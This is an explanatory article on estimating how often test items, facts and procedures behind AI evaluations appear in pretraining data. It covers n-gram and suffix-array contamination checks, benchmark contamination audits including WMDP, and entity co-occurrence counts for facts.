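# Estimating how often the skill behind an AI evaluation appears in pretraining data

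## What it means for a skill to appear in training data

A large language model produces text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text that usually contains trillions of tokens. They and others later run evaluations, which test what the model can do using individual questions or tasks called items. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model knows or can do something that could enable serious harm, for example in biology or hacking.

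Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of the items correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge. The answers appeared hundreds of times in the first model's training data, in textbooks, lecture notes and forum threads. The second model's training data contained hardly any of them, and it reached the answers by reasoning from more general knowledge. The score doesn't distinguish the two models, but a model that reasons its way to answers may also solve problems that have no published answer, while one that only repeats its training data may not.

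A model can answer a test item by recall, repeating material from its training data, or by general skill, the ability to solve comparable items it was not trained on. To judge how much each contributes to a score, an evaluator needs to know the model's exposure, which is the number of times a given text, fact, task or method appeared in training, counting repeats. Nobody can observe exposure perfectly, so researchers approximate it with frequency estimates drawn from the training corpus, a substitute corpus or the model's own behaviour.

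### The stages of training

Exposure to a skill can come from any stage of training. Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 released the data for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of that text comes from web pages, and most of the rest is academic papers and computer code. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens of text, such as mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked chains of reasoning, chosen to strengthen particular abilities. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens trains the model to handle long documents. Finally, post-training turns the model into an assistant using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it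 solves a problem.

Mid-training accounts for less than 2 percent of the tokens, but an evaluator cannot ignore it. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining partly because such data has an outsized effect on evaluation results. A count over the pretraining corpus alone could therefore miss the very copies that raise a score. Post-training data can hold test items too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning datasets. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.)

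### Where counting is possible

All of this requires access to the training text, which outsiders don't have for most models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of them, the developers had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, but too little about the training data for anyone to reconstruct it. The other 14 provided enough information to do so. None of the 41 met the audit's requirement on overlap between training data and tests, because even the developers who measured overlap did so only for selected benchmarks.

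Research on exposure therefore relies on a few open corpora and the models trained on them. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman et al., 2021) is a corpus of 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, code and web pages. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) introduced 16 models trained on it, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models form two sets of eight, and every model in a set was trained on the same text in the same order. *Pythia* also provides 154 checkpoints of each model and a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of every training batch, so a researcher can work out what text a model had been trained on by a given step, and how often.

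Pythia's drawback is its age. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) points out that Pythia's largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Olmicro is a suite of five models meant as a modern successor, and its training data and 1,707 saved states are open to anyone. Its largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters, while Olmo 3 goes up to 32 billion. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another recent release with its data mixtures.

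Two much larger collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) published a pool of 240 trillion tokens, usually known as DCLM, and a filtered set of 3.8 trillion. They chose not to remove test items from the pool, but supplied tools for measuring the overlap. FineWeb, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published in *The FineWeb Datasets*, contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. When a model was trained on one of these corpora, a count in that corpus is direct evidence about the model. When a model's training data is secret, researchers may search one of these instead, as a proxy corpus. The count is then good evidence about the web but weaker evidence about the model.

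### Five things to count

A researcher with access to the whole corpus must still decide what to look for. One example is a multiple-choice question about the approximate temperature at which water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres. The choices are 80, 90, 100 and 110 °C, and the answer is 90 °C.

The narrowest unit is the item itself, and an exact-text search can find pages that print the question word for word. A semantic duplicate is a training text that shares little wording with an item but states the same task or supplies what solves it. An exact-text search would miss, for example, a traveller's post about how hot the kettle gets in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres, with a reply that gives the answer. Spiesberger and colleagues also accept a text that poses a broader task, if learning to do that task is enough to solve the item. One of their examples starts from a programming exercise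 that asks for a function to flatten a nested list (a list that contains other lists). In Olmo 3's mid-training data, they found a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

A researcher might instead estimate how often the fact appears by counting passages that mention both "3,000 metres" and "90 °C". This co-occurrence count includes the tables of boiling points the researcher wants, but also irrelevant passages, such as a hiking blog post about a 90 °C sauna below a 3,000-metre pass.

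The procedure is different again. Air pressure falls with height, and water boils at the temperature where its vapour pressure equals the surrounding pressure. At 3,000 metres the air pressure is about 70 kilopascals, so water boils at about 90 °C. A worked example about a pressure cooker uses the same reasoning, even though it doesn't mention a mountain and its answer is above 100 °C.

Finally, a skill could count as appearing whenever a page covers its topic, which might be heat and changes of state or, more coarsely, all of science. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web text into just 24 topics, so most pages that share a topic with the boiling question have nothing to do with boiling.

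The counts below are invented, but the spread between them is the point.

| Unit | A text that would count | Invented count |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A quiz page that prints the question word for word | 3 |
| Semantic duplicate | The exchange about the kettle in the hut | 45 |
| Fact or entity pair | A table with 3,000 metres beside 90 °C | 600 |
| Procedure | A worked example about a pressure cooker | 8,000 |
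| Topic | Any page about heat and changes of state | 2,000,000 |

Counts of three and two million can both be correct because they count different units. The right unit depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator testing whether the model memorised this question should count occurrences of the item, while one testing whether it can work out boiling points should count occurrences of the procedure. A text can contain one unit without another. The table of boiling points gives the fact without any method, and the pressure cooker example gives the method without the fact. Comparing the counts therefore helps the evaluator interpret a correct answer. If the training data contains many copies of the fact and few of the procedure, the answer looks more like recall, while the opposite pattern suggests that the model had to work out some of the answer.

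Topic counts are too coarse to settle how a model answered any one question, but they can show what kinds of text an ability draws on. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports a study in which Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of Olmo 3's training documents, spread over 576 categories of topic and format. They estimated how strongly each category had influenced the model's answers on four tests. Literature and conversation had an unusually strong influence on answers about social situations. When the pair made the model unlearn the most influential documents in the literature category, its social reasoning score fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. No single page contains the answer to social reasoning, so an exact count of test items in the training data would have done little to explain the score.

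### Contamination and exposure to a skill

Contamination is a narrower term than exposure. It means that an evaluation's own items or their answers appear in the training data. If the developer in the boiling example deleted the three quiz pages, the test would no longer be contaminated, but the 8,000 worked examples would still be in the training data.

Worked examples can properly stay in the training data, since models are supposed to learn from them, as students do. But it is a mistake to read "no contamination" as "the model had never seen anything like this". While contamination stops a test from measuring what it claims to measure, exposure to the skill leaves the test valid but changes what we can infer from the score about problems less similar to the training data.

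### From copies to exposures

A corpus search returns copies, and a model may read a copy several times or never. Exposure adds up the readings over all the data sources:

E = Σₛ (cₛ × pₛ)

Here cₛ is the number of copies in source s, and pₛ is the number of passes training makes over s. Suppose 40 of the 45 semantic duplicates in the table are in ordinary web text, which the model reads once, and the other 5 are in mid-training data, which it reads four times. The exposure is then 40 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 60. The mid-training copies account for a third of that exposure, although they are only a ninth of the duplicates.

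Real training runs also repeat some sources more than others. One full pass over the Pile includes its Wikipedia text three times, its biomedical papers from PubMed Central twice and its web pages once. A sentence with one copy in each of those sources therefore has three copies and six exposures. Six is slightly too high for the Pythia models trained on the standard Pile, because Biderman and colleagues stopped at about 300 billion of its 334 billion tokens. If the unused tenth was random, the expected number of exposures is nearer 5.4. For this reason, they urge anyone who studies the effect of the data to count with their batch-rebuilding tool.

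The gap between corpus and training is wider for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of about 9 trillion tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that they drew from it. Dividing each source's size in the mix by its size in the pool gives the average number of passes: about 4.5 for mathematical web pages, 3 for code, and less than 0.7 for Wikipedia and Wikibooks. For general web text, the number also depends on a quality score. In their example, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages are dropped and the highest-scoring 5 percent appear seven times. If the pool holds one copy of a page, a search of the pool would count it once, whichever group it belongs to.

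The number of copies of a text in a corpus depends on how the corpus's builders handled duplicates. For Olmo 3, removing repeated web documents cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots, because models they trained on globally deduplicated text did worse. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times.

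The formula simplifies by giving every exposure the same weight. Repeating a document brings rapidly diminishing returns after a handful of passes, according to earlier work that Ettinger and colleagues cite, so training on one page sixty times probably teaches a model less than training once on each of sixty different pages. Timing may matter less than expected, since a passage's position in the training order did not affect whether the Pythia models memorised it. That finding concerns word-for-word memory within a single pretraining run and may not apply to a mid-training stage with different data. The formula fits reinforcement learning worst, because the model attempts problems and may never train on a written solution.

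### A public test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for a model's hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, compiled 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157.) They built the test to measure hazardous knowledge and to give researchers a common way to evaluate unlearning, the removal of such knowledge from a model.

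The questions are called a "proxy" because publishing truly dangerous ones would itself be dangerous. The question writers instead covered knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, and they removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private set. Zephyr-7B, the only model they tested on both sets, scored about the same on the two sets, both before unlearning and after it. This is some evidence that the proxy works, but it comes from a single model.

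WMDP tests only knowledge. The model never has to plan, carry out or repair anything. It picks one of four answers, so guessing alone scores 25 percent. Li and colleagues say that high-scoring models "are not necessarily unsafe", since they may be unable to combine what they know into a working sequence of steps.

In their results, Yi-34B scored 75.3 percent on the biology questions and Mixtral-8x7B scored 74.8, which is nearly the same. Mixtral's pretraining data is not public, as Penedo and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot count how often the answers appear in it. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the similar scores whether the two models reached them in the same way.

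The Pile predates WMDP by three years, so it cannot contain WMDP's questions. But it does contain 90 GiB of biomedical papers, each included twice in a full pass through the dataset, and WMDP bases its biology questions on published papers of the same general kind. A model trained on the Pile could therefore have considerable exposure to the facts WMDP tests, even with no contamination.

Agentic tests give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, and grade whether it reaches the goal over many steps, recovering from its own mistakes on the way. Knowledge benchmarks are quicker to run but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Copies of a WMDP question and of the fact behind it in the training data may entirely explain a correct answer.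 Such copies rarely explain success on a long agentic task, so the evaluator has to estimate how often the procedures it requires appear in the training data, and procedures are much harder to search for than a string of words.

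## Counting exact text

The most direct way to estimate exposure is to search the training data for an item's exact words. Developers began doing this to find test questions and either delete them or report how many there were. They usually break each question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and search for those. Searching for the whole question would miss copies that have gained or lost a few words.

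### Matching n-grams

Suppose the boiling question reads, "At an altitude of 3,000 metres, water boils at approximately which of these temperatures?" A program first normalises the text, typically by converting it to lower case and stripping the punctuation, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It then splits the 14 words into every overlapping run of n words, called an n-gram. This gives 14 − n + 1 n-grams, so the question has twelve 3-grams, seven 8-grams or two 13-grams. The program does the same to the training text and flags the question if enough of its n-grams appear there.

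The table shows how many of the question's n-grams appear in each of four invented training texts.

| Training text | 3-grams (of 12) | 8-grams (of 7) | 13-grams (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question without its commas | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| The same question with "roughly" for "approximately" | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| "The village sits at an altitude of 3,000 metres, and its ski lifts open in December." | 4 | 0 | 0 |
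| "How hot does a kettle get in a hut 3,000 metres up?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a single match is enough, 3-grams wrongly flag the ski village, while 13-grams miss the question with one changed word. Here, 8-grams avoid both errors. None of the three finds the kettle question, because it is a semantic duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that n-gram filters fail to detect such duplicates.

Even long n-grams can match by accident. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a filter that combines 13-grams with 7-grams and ignores a list of common 13-grams. One of these is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which contains only the answer choices of a multiple-choice question.

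A developer can also require a larger share of the n-grams to match instead of lengthening them. A threshold of half the 3-grams would flag the reworded question (9 of 12) but not the ski village text (4 of 12). But no threshold works in every case. For the DCLM corpus, Li and colleagues judged that a 20 percent overlap might flag many uncontaminated texts and that 80 percent might be too high to flag every contaminated one.

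The share depends on what the program counts. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compares four scores, which can differ widely, as the reworded question shows. With 8-grams, 2 of 7 match, or 29 percent. Those two cover the first nine words, so the share of matched words is 9 of 14, or 64 percent. The longest unbroken match is the same nine words, so that score is also 64 percent. If the program can skip one mismatched word, it matches 13 of the 14, or 93 percent. The paper's versions count tokens instead of words, but the arithmetic is the same. A rule that flags anything above 80 percent would therefore catch this copy only under the score that allows a skipped word.

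Normalisation also affects which matches a search finds. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a 13-gram check that first removes common English words such as "of" and "which". This focuses the search on substantive words, but it would leave only seven words of the boiling question, too few for a 13-gram.

### The rules for GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's rule for GPT-3 became a common default. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and a test. It removed each match along with a 200-character window around it, discarded leftover pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped any document that broke into more than ten pieces. An earlier version deleted the whole document after one match, which could needlessly remove an entire book because a test passage from Wikipedia quoted one line of it.

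The filter ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. This exception makes sense for a filter but not for a frequency estimate, because it would leave a test question copied onto a dozen websites out of the count.

A bug also made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI found the bug after training, when retraining would have cost too much, so it measured the remaining overlap instead. It called an item "dirty" if any of its n-grams appeared in the training data, with n between 8 and 13 for most tests, depending on the length of the test's shorter items. By this measure, 8,898 of the 9,536 items in DROP, a reading comprehension test, were dirty. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on the whole test and 29.5 on the clean items. The matching documents contained only the passage, which the model is given during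 the test anyway, and not the questions or answers. OpenAI thought the gap was more likely due to the few clean items being a different kind of item than to memorised answers.

Newer audits have the same problem. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applies the 13-gram rule to twelve tests and finds matches for under 0.3 percent of items in nine of them. In the other three, the matches come from shared passages rather than leaked answers.

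For GPT-4, OpenAI switched from matching words to matching characters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes removing all spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character pieces of each item, and calling the item contaminated if any of them appears in a training document. This rule can find copies with different punctuation or line breaks, but it can miss a copy with one changed word. The boiling question has 73 characters after stripping, and every 50-character piece of it includes "approximately", so the rule would miss the version with "roughly". The rule also ignores answers, so its matches don't show whether a document contains the question alone or the question with its answer. OpenAI removed the contaminated items, scored the model again and found very little difference overall.

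*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the different rules other developers used. For PaLM, Google treated an item as contaminated when at least 70 percent of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta counted the tokens in matching runs longer than ten tokens and allowed up to four mismatches. Contamination rates measured under different rules therefore can't be compared.

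### Olmo 3's tool

A more recent tool, decon, is better at matching text that has been edited. Ai2 built it for Olmo 3 and used it on the data for mid-training and for the long-document stage, which draws on the same sources. Ettinger and colleagues focused on these late stages because some earlier studies, unlike the Pythia experiments, suggest that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

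Almost no n-gram in a training corpus matches a test, so decon avoids checking all of them. It first builds a table that maps each n-gram in the tests to the items that contain it. Then it samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals. When one of them is in the table, the tool expands the match to the left and right, keeping track of which items still fit, and drops an item only after 11 misses. This lets it follow a copy across inserted, deleted or altered words. It scores the overlap between the training passage T and the question Q as

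O = Σ idf(x) for x in both T and Q ÷ Σ idf(y) for all y in Q

where x and y are distinct n-grams. The weight idf (inverse document frequency) is larger for n-grams that occur in few documents, so "water boils at" would normally add more to the score than "which of these".

The tool then looks for the answer near the question. By default, the question counts for 75 percent of the score and the answer for 25. If the item has a passage, the weights are 70 for the question, 20 for the answer and 10 for the passage, since the page that supplied the passage may have nothing to do with the test. For short questions, some of the weight moves from the question to the other parts. The first version did not divide the score this way. It mishandled DROP, whose items are short questions about passages, and a preprocessing fault made it fail on SQuAD v2, another reading test. A report of "no contamination"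 from that version would have reflected errors in the tool.

Much of the contamination came from training datasets that other groups had compiled, such as Flan, which inserts test items into templates. Some contained entire validation or test sets. To measure the effect, Ettinger and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens with the contaminated texts and on 100 billion without them. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva mathematics test were substantially higher with contamination. Part of the gain on DROP may come from legitimate practice, because the tool had also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's own training examples. Many exact copies don't guarantee a higher score, however. The data contained the complete test for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the model scored higher without it. The developers of another open model, Marin, had seen the same result and attributed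 it to a mismatch between the formats of the leaked problems and the test.

Contamination reports can also look reassuring when they give the share of training documents flagged rather than the share of test questions matched. In *FLUX* (2026), decon flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, or four in a million, but these overlapped with 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports both rates for its post-training data. The developers removed about 0.09 percent of their samples, but these matched 6 percent of the questions in 30 benchmarks. They used embeddings and a language model as judge alongside n-grams, because string matching misses paraphrases and translations. The share of test questions with a match is more useful for estimating exposure.

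### Indexing a whole corpus

A tool like decon stores the tests and reads through the corpus, so checking a new test means reading the corpus again. To look up any string without rereading the corpus, a researcher needs an index of it. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds one from suffix arrays.

A suffix of a text is everything from a given position to the end. The text "water boils when hot water boils over" has seven words, numbered here from 0 to 6, so it has seven suffixes, one for each starting position. The table lists them in alphabetical order.

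| Rank | Suffix | Starting position | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boils over | 5 | water |
| 2 | boils when hot water boils over | 1 | water |
| 3 | hot water boils over | 3 | when |
| 4 | over | 6 | boils |
| 5 | water boils over | 4 | hot |
| 6 | water boils when hot water boils over | 0 | (none) |
| 7 | when hot water boils over | 2 | boils |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 5, 1, 3, 6, 4, 0, 2. Because the suffixes are in alphabetical order, those that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To count "water boils", the program starts in the middle, at rank 4. "Over" comes before "water boils" alphabetically, so any matches are in ranks 5 to 7. The middle of that range, rank 6, is a match. Rank 5 also matches, so it is the first match. Rank 7, "when hot", comes after "water boils" alphabetically, so rank 6 is the last match. The count is 6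 − 5 + 1 = 2, and the array gives the positions of both copies, 4 and 0.

Each comparison halves the range, so the search stays fast as the text grows. In a single array of five trillion entries, finding either end of the block would take at most 43 comparisons. Liu and colleagues indexed roughly that many tokens, from the Pile and three other open corpora. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the suffix array, or about 35 terabytes in all. On one of the corpora, RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase. A plain table of every 5-gram in a corpus of that size would fill 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to count longer phrases.

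### A smaller index

Seven bytes per token is still expensive for the web as a whole. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, turned to the FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. Its core is the last column of the table, the word before each suffix. That column contains the words of the text in a scrambled order, and a program can unscramble it, so the index doesn't have to store the text separately. (A real FM-index adds an end marker, which the table leaves out.)

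The program searches for a phrase from its last word to its first. To count "water boils", it first finds the suffixes that start with "boils", which are at ranks 1 and 2. The word before each of them is "water", so the count is again 2. Each additional word in a phrase adds one more step.

Infini-gram mini works on bytes instead of words and compresses the column by giving common symbols shorter codes. It also keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and recalculates the others as needed. The index is 44 percent the size of the text, about 7 percent of what a full suffix array would require. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine. Compression makes searches slower. Rebuilding a 3,000-character passage from the DCLM corpus takes about 4.5 seconds, compared with milliseconds in the original infini-gram.

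### An audit of 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues used the index to check 24 benchmarks against the Pile, the filtered DCLM set and a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025. They cut each item into 50-character strings, one starting at every word, and calculated the share that appeared in the corpus. An item was "dirty" at 80 percent or more, "suspicious" from 20 to 80 percent, and otherwise clean. For larger tests they checked a sample of up to 1,000 items. These are the seven benchmarks with the highest dirty rates in the DCLM set:

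| Benchmark | Pile (% dirty) | DCLM (% dirty) | January 2025 crawl (% dirty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 8.0 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 |
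| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

At the other extreme, HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, had no dirty items in any of the three corpora. But 341 of its 1,000 sampled items were suspicious in DCLM, so that result depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold.

Xu and colleagues also used a language model to sort the dirty items by the text around each match. In DCLM, 82.6 percent of them appeared with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and another 2.1 percent appeared with the answer in other words. The question appeared without its answer for 10.9 percent, compared with 30.2 percent in the January 2025 crawl. A few matches were accidental, such as the question "Where do you buy vegetables?" appearing among unrelated lines of dialogue.

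These proportions are rough. The judge was given only about 850 characters around one match, so it would have missed an answer key further down the page. For the reading tests, the audit searched for the passage rather than the question. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, and its answers are phrases from those passages, so any page that reproduces the article would seem to contain the answer even if the question never appeared there. By the audit's counts, SQuAD and CoQA make up more than a quarter of the dirty items in DCLM. The figures for ARC and MMLU, where the audit searched for the questions, are better evidence of contamination.

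Some of the matching pages were sources of the questions, such as a site that publishes problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Others were quiz sites, or blog posts and research papers that quoted a test item as an example. Most of the GSM8K matches in the January 2025 crawl came from a single dataset derived from GSM8K. That dataset was made to test whether models can spot errors, so it contained deliberately wrong solutions instead of the correct answers.

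One page or dataset can therefore change a benchmark's rate a lot. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, tracks the same 24 core benchmarks across eight corpora. It lists GSM8K as 0.7 percent dirty in one 2025 crawl, 74.2 percent in the next and 7.3 percent in the one after. The rate for MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, rose and fell over the same crawls.

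The 24 core benchmarks don't include WMDP or any other test of hazardous knowledge. Anyone can submit a benchmark by uploading it or pointing to a public dataset, and the results appear in a separate community list. This would work for WMDP, whose questions are already public, but it is a poor option for a private set of dangerous questions because the evaluator would have to hand them over to have them checked.

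### What a count means

The filters for GPT-3 and GPT-4 strip out punctuation before comparing texts, but infini-gram and infini-gram mini search the text as it stands. A changed comma, a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to prevent a match, and infini-gram mini is also case-sensitive. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026), which pairs copy counts with tests of whether a text was in the training data, therefore treats the exact count as a minimum. The true number of copies, including those with trivial differences, may be much higher.

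A longer passage is more likely to differ somewhere from the copies in the corpus, which makes an exact search miss them. Nik Khah took 12 passages from six well-known novels and extended each search string from 6 words to 40. Most counts held steady, but a minority fell by a factor of ten or more somewhere beyond 25 words, and one reached zero within ten words. A paragraph of 140 words typically returned zero, although the corpus held many copies of the books. Nik Khah settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words, which are long enough to identify the book but short enough to match despite reformatting. An evaluator who searches for a long test question and gets zero should likewise try its individual sentences before concluding that the question is absent.

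A zero can also mean that the search failed. An index that is offline, overloaded or unable to parse the query returns nothing, which is easy to mistake for a count of zero. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with a phrase that was certainly in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and discarded the batch if its count was zero.

The count is a lower bound on copies in the indexed text, but the model may have seen more or fewer copies than that. OpenAI searched its full corpus for overlaps but trained GPT-3 on only 40 percent of the filtered Common Crawl documents, so the model never saw some of the matches. Nik Khah's study leaves out any copies in the final training stage of the OLMo 2 models, because the index didn't cover that data. For a short string, the count isn't a lower bound on exposure to the item, because it includes accidental matches like the one about vegetables.

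To count how often a fact appears, rather than a question, a researcher can use infini-gram to find documents that contain several strings at once, such as "3,000 metres" and "90 °C". Infini-gram mini can't do this efficiently because it would have to work out the position of every match for each string, and common strings have far too many matches.

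## Counting entities and facts, and how well the counts predict recall

Researchers usually estimate a model's exposure to a fact by counting how often the entities in that fact appear together in the pretraining data, because an exact-text search misses passages that word the fact differently. They can then check whether the model does better on facts with higher counts.

### Making a fact countable

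Most of this research treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born in, Florence. The relation is hard to search for because writers express it in so many ways ("a native of", "the city of his birth"), so the usual count leaves it out. If D(s) is the set of passages that mention the subject and D(a) is the set that mention the answer, the co-occurrence count is the number of passages in both sets:

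C(s, a) = |D(s) ∩ D(a)|

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) built the best-known pipeline for this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database such as Wikidata, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" match the same entry, so the pipeline counts them together. The linking took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The pipeline records which documents mention each entity. For each test question, it picks the most common entity among the accepted answers, pairs it with the entity in the question that co-occurs with it most often, and counts the documents that mention both.

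A page can contain two names without stating the fact that connects them. For example, one question asks which New York building by a particular architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page might name the architect and the Chrysler Building without mentioning brick or height. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something relevant, and the remaining 40 percent were no help. A count of 1,000 from this pipeline might therefore include about 330 documents that give the answer.

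The pipeline also discards questions with a count of zero, on the grounds that the linker has probably made a mistake. This is reasonable for well-known trivia, but the study therefore can't show how models perform on facts missing from the training data.

### Names, aliases and pronouns

Plain string matching takes less compute than entity linking, but it works poorly when a name has several meanings or a passage uses no name. Suppose a researcher wants to count passages that link the American football player Josh Allen to his team, the Buffalo Bills. The four passages below are invented.

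| Passage | Full names only | Names and aliases | Entity annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Josh Allen threw three touchdowns for the Buffalo Bills." | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| "Allen has played for Buffalo since 2018." | Missed | Counted | Counted |
| "Josh Allen visited a children's hospital in Buffalo." | Left out | Wrongly counted | Left out |
| "He has led the team to the playoffs six times." | Missed | Missed | Counted |

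Adding "Allen" and "Buffalo" as aliases finds the second passage but also matches the third, where "Buffalo" means the city. The fourth passage requires coreference resolution, which uses the rest of the document to work out who "he" is and which team "the team" is.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated all of English Wikipedia in this way and trained 12 small models on it. Their annotations come from three sources. Wikipedia's hyperlinks are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention of an entity in an article. An entity linker finds further explicit names and gives each match a confidence score. A coreference model groups mentions that refer to the same thing, so "the team" is labelled as the Buffalo Bills if "Buffalo Bills" is in the same group. They annotated each article before splitting it into training chunks, so a chunk that mentions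 only "Allen" still counts towards Josh Allen.

To compare their annotated index with string matching, Gottesman and colleagues retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether each chunk mentioned the entity. At least 97 percent of the chunks from the annotated index were correct, however many they retrieved. Precision fell to 84 percent for a case-sensitive search on the full name, and to 27 percent for a search that ignored case and included aliases. The annotated index also found more correct chunks than each string method for 66 to 80 percent of the entities.

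The gain matters most for less common entities. The index found at least 20 more correct chunks than the best string method for 40 percent of medium-frequency entities. For the rarest entities it usually found only a few more, but that is a large share when an entity has fewer than ten mentions. These two groups make up 99.7 percent of the entities in Wikipedia. Coreference added little to the measured results, though the test probably understated its benefit because the judge often couldn't identify who "he" was from a single chunk.

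Annotating 3.6 billion tokens this accurately took five days on eight high-end GPUs. At the same rate, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text would take those GPUs about 22 years, so studies of larger corpora usually use cruder methods. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), for example, covers only 215 countries and territories, and adds together the counts for variants such as "U.S.A." and "the U.S." It calculates these totals for every saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-13B, counting only the text the model had been trained on by then.

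Combining the counts for an entity's name variants seems worthwhile. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with both the frequency of the entity and the frequency of the name used in the question. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the entity's frequency, which suggests that what a model learns under one name is partly available under another.

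### Checking that a sentence states the fact

A stricter method is to look for a sentence that states the fact. *MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests techniques for drawing knowledge out of a model, so its questions had to be about facts that OLMo 2 had certainly had a chance to learn. The starting set was 3,254 facts that a relation-extraction program had found in a 2022 copy of Wikipedia.

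For each fact, they collected the sentences in the source article that mention both the subject and the object, under any alias. They then ran the program on each sentence alone and kept those from which it extracted the same fact again. This removes sentences that mention Dante and Florence but concern his exile. Finally, they used infini-gram to search OLMo 2's pretraining corpus for exact matches of the remaining sentences, and kept the fact if at least one appeared.

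Only 1,303 facts, or 40 percent, passed, though the others may well appear in the corpus in different words. MAPLE's check therefore misses many relevant documents, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' co-occurrence count includes many irrelevant ones. The check is better for establishing that a model was trained on a fact at all than for estimating how often the fact appeared. Joo and colleagues themselves used Wikipedia page views to sort their facts into common and rare.

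### Accuracy and the logarithm of the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested two model families with public training data, BLOOM (up to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (up to 20 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions people had typed into Google. Each model saw four worked examples and then answered from memory. The researchers grouped the questions by relevant-document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and calculated accuracy for each group.

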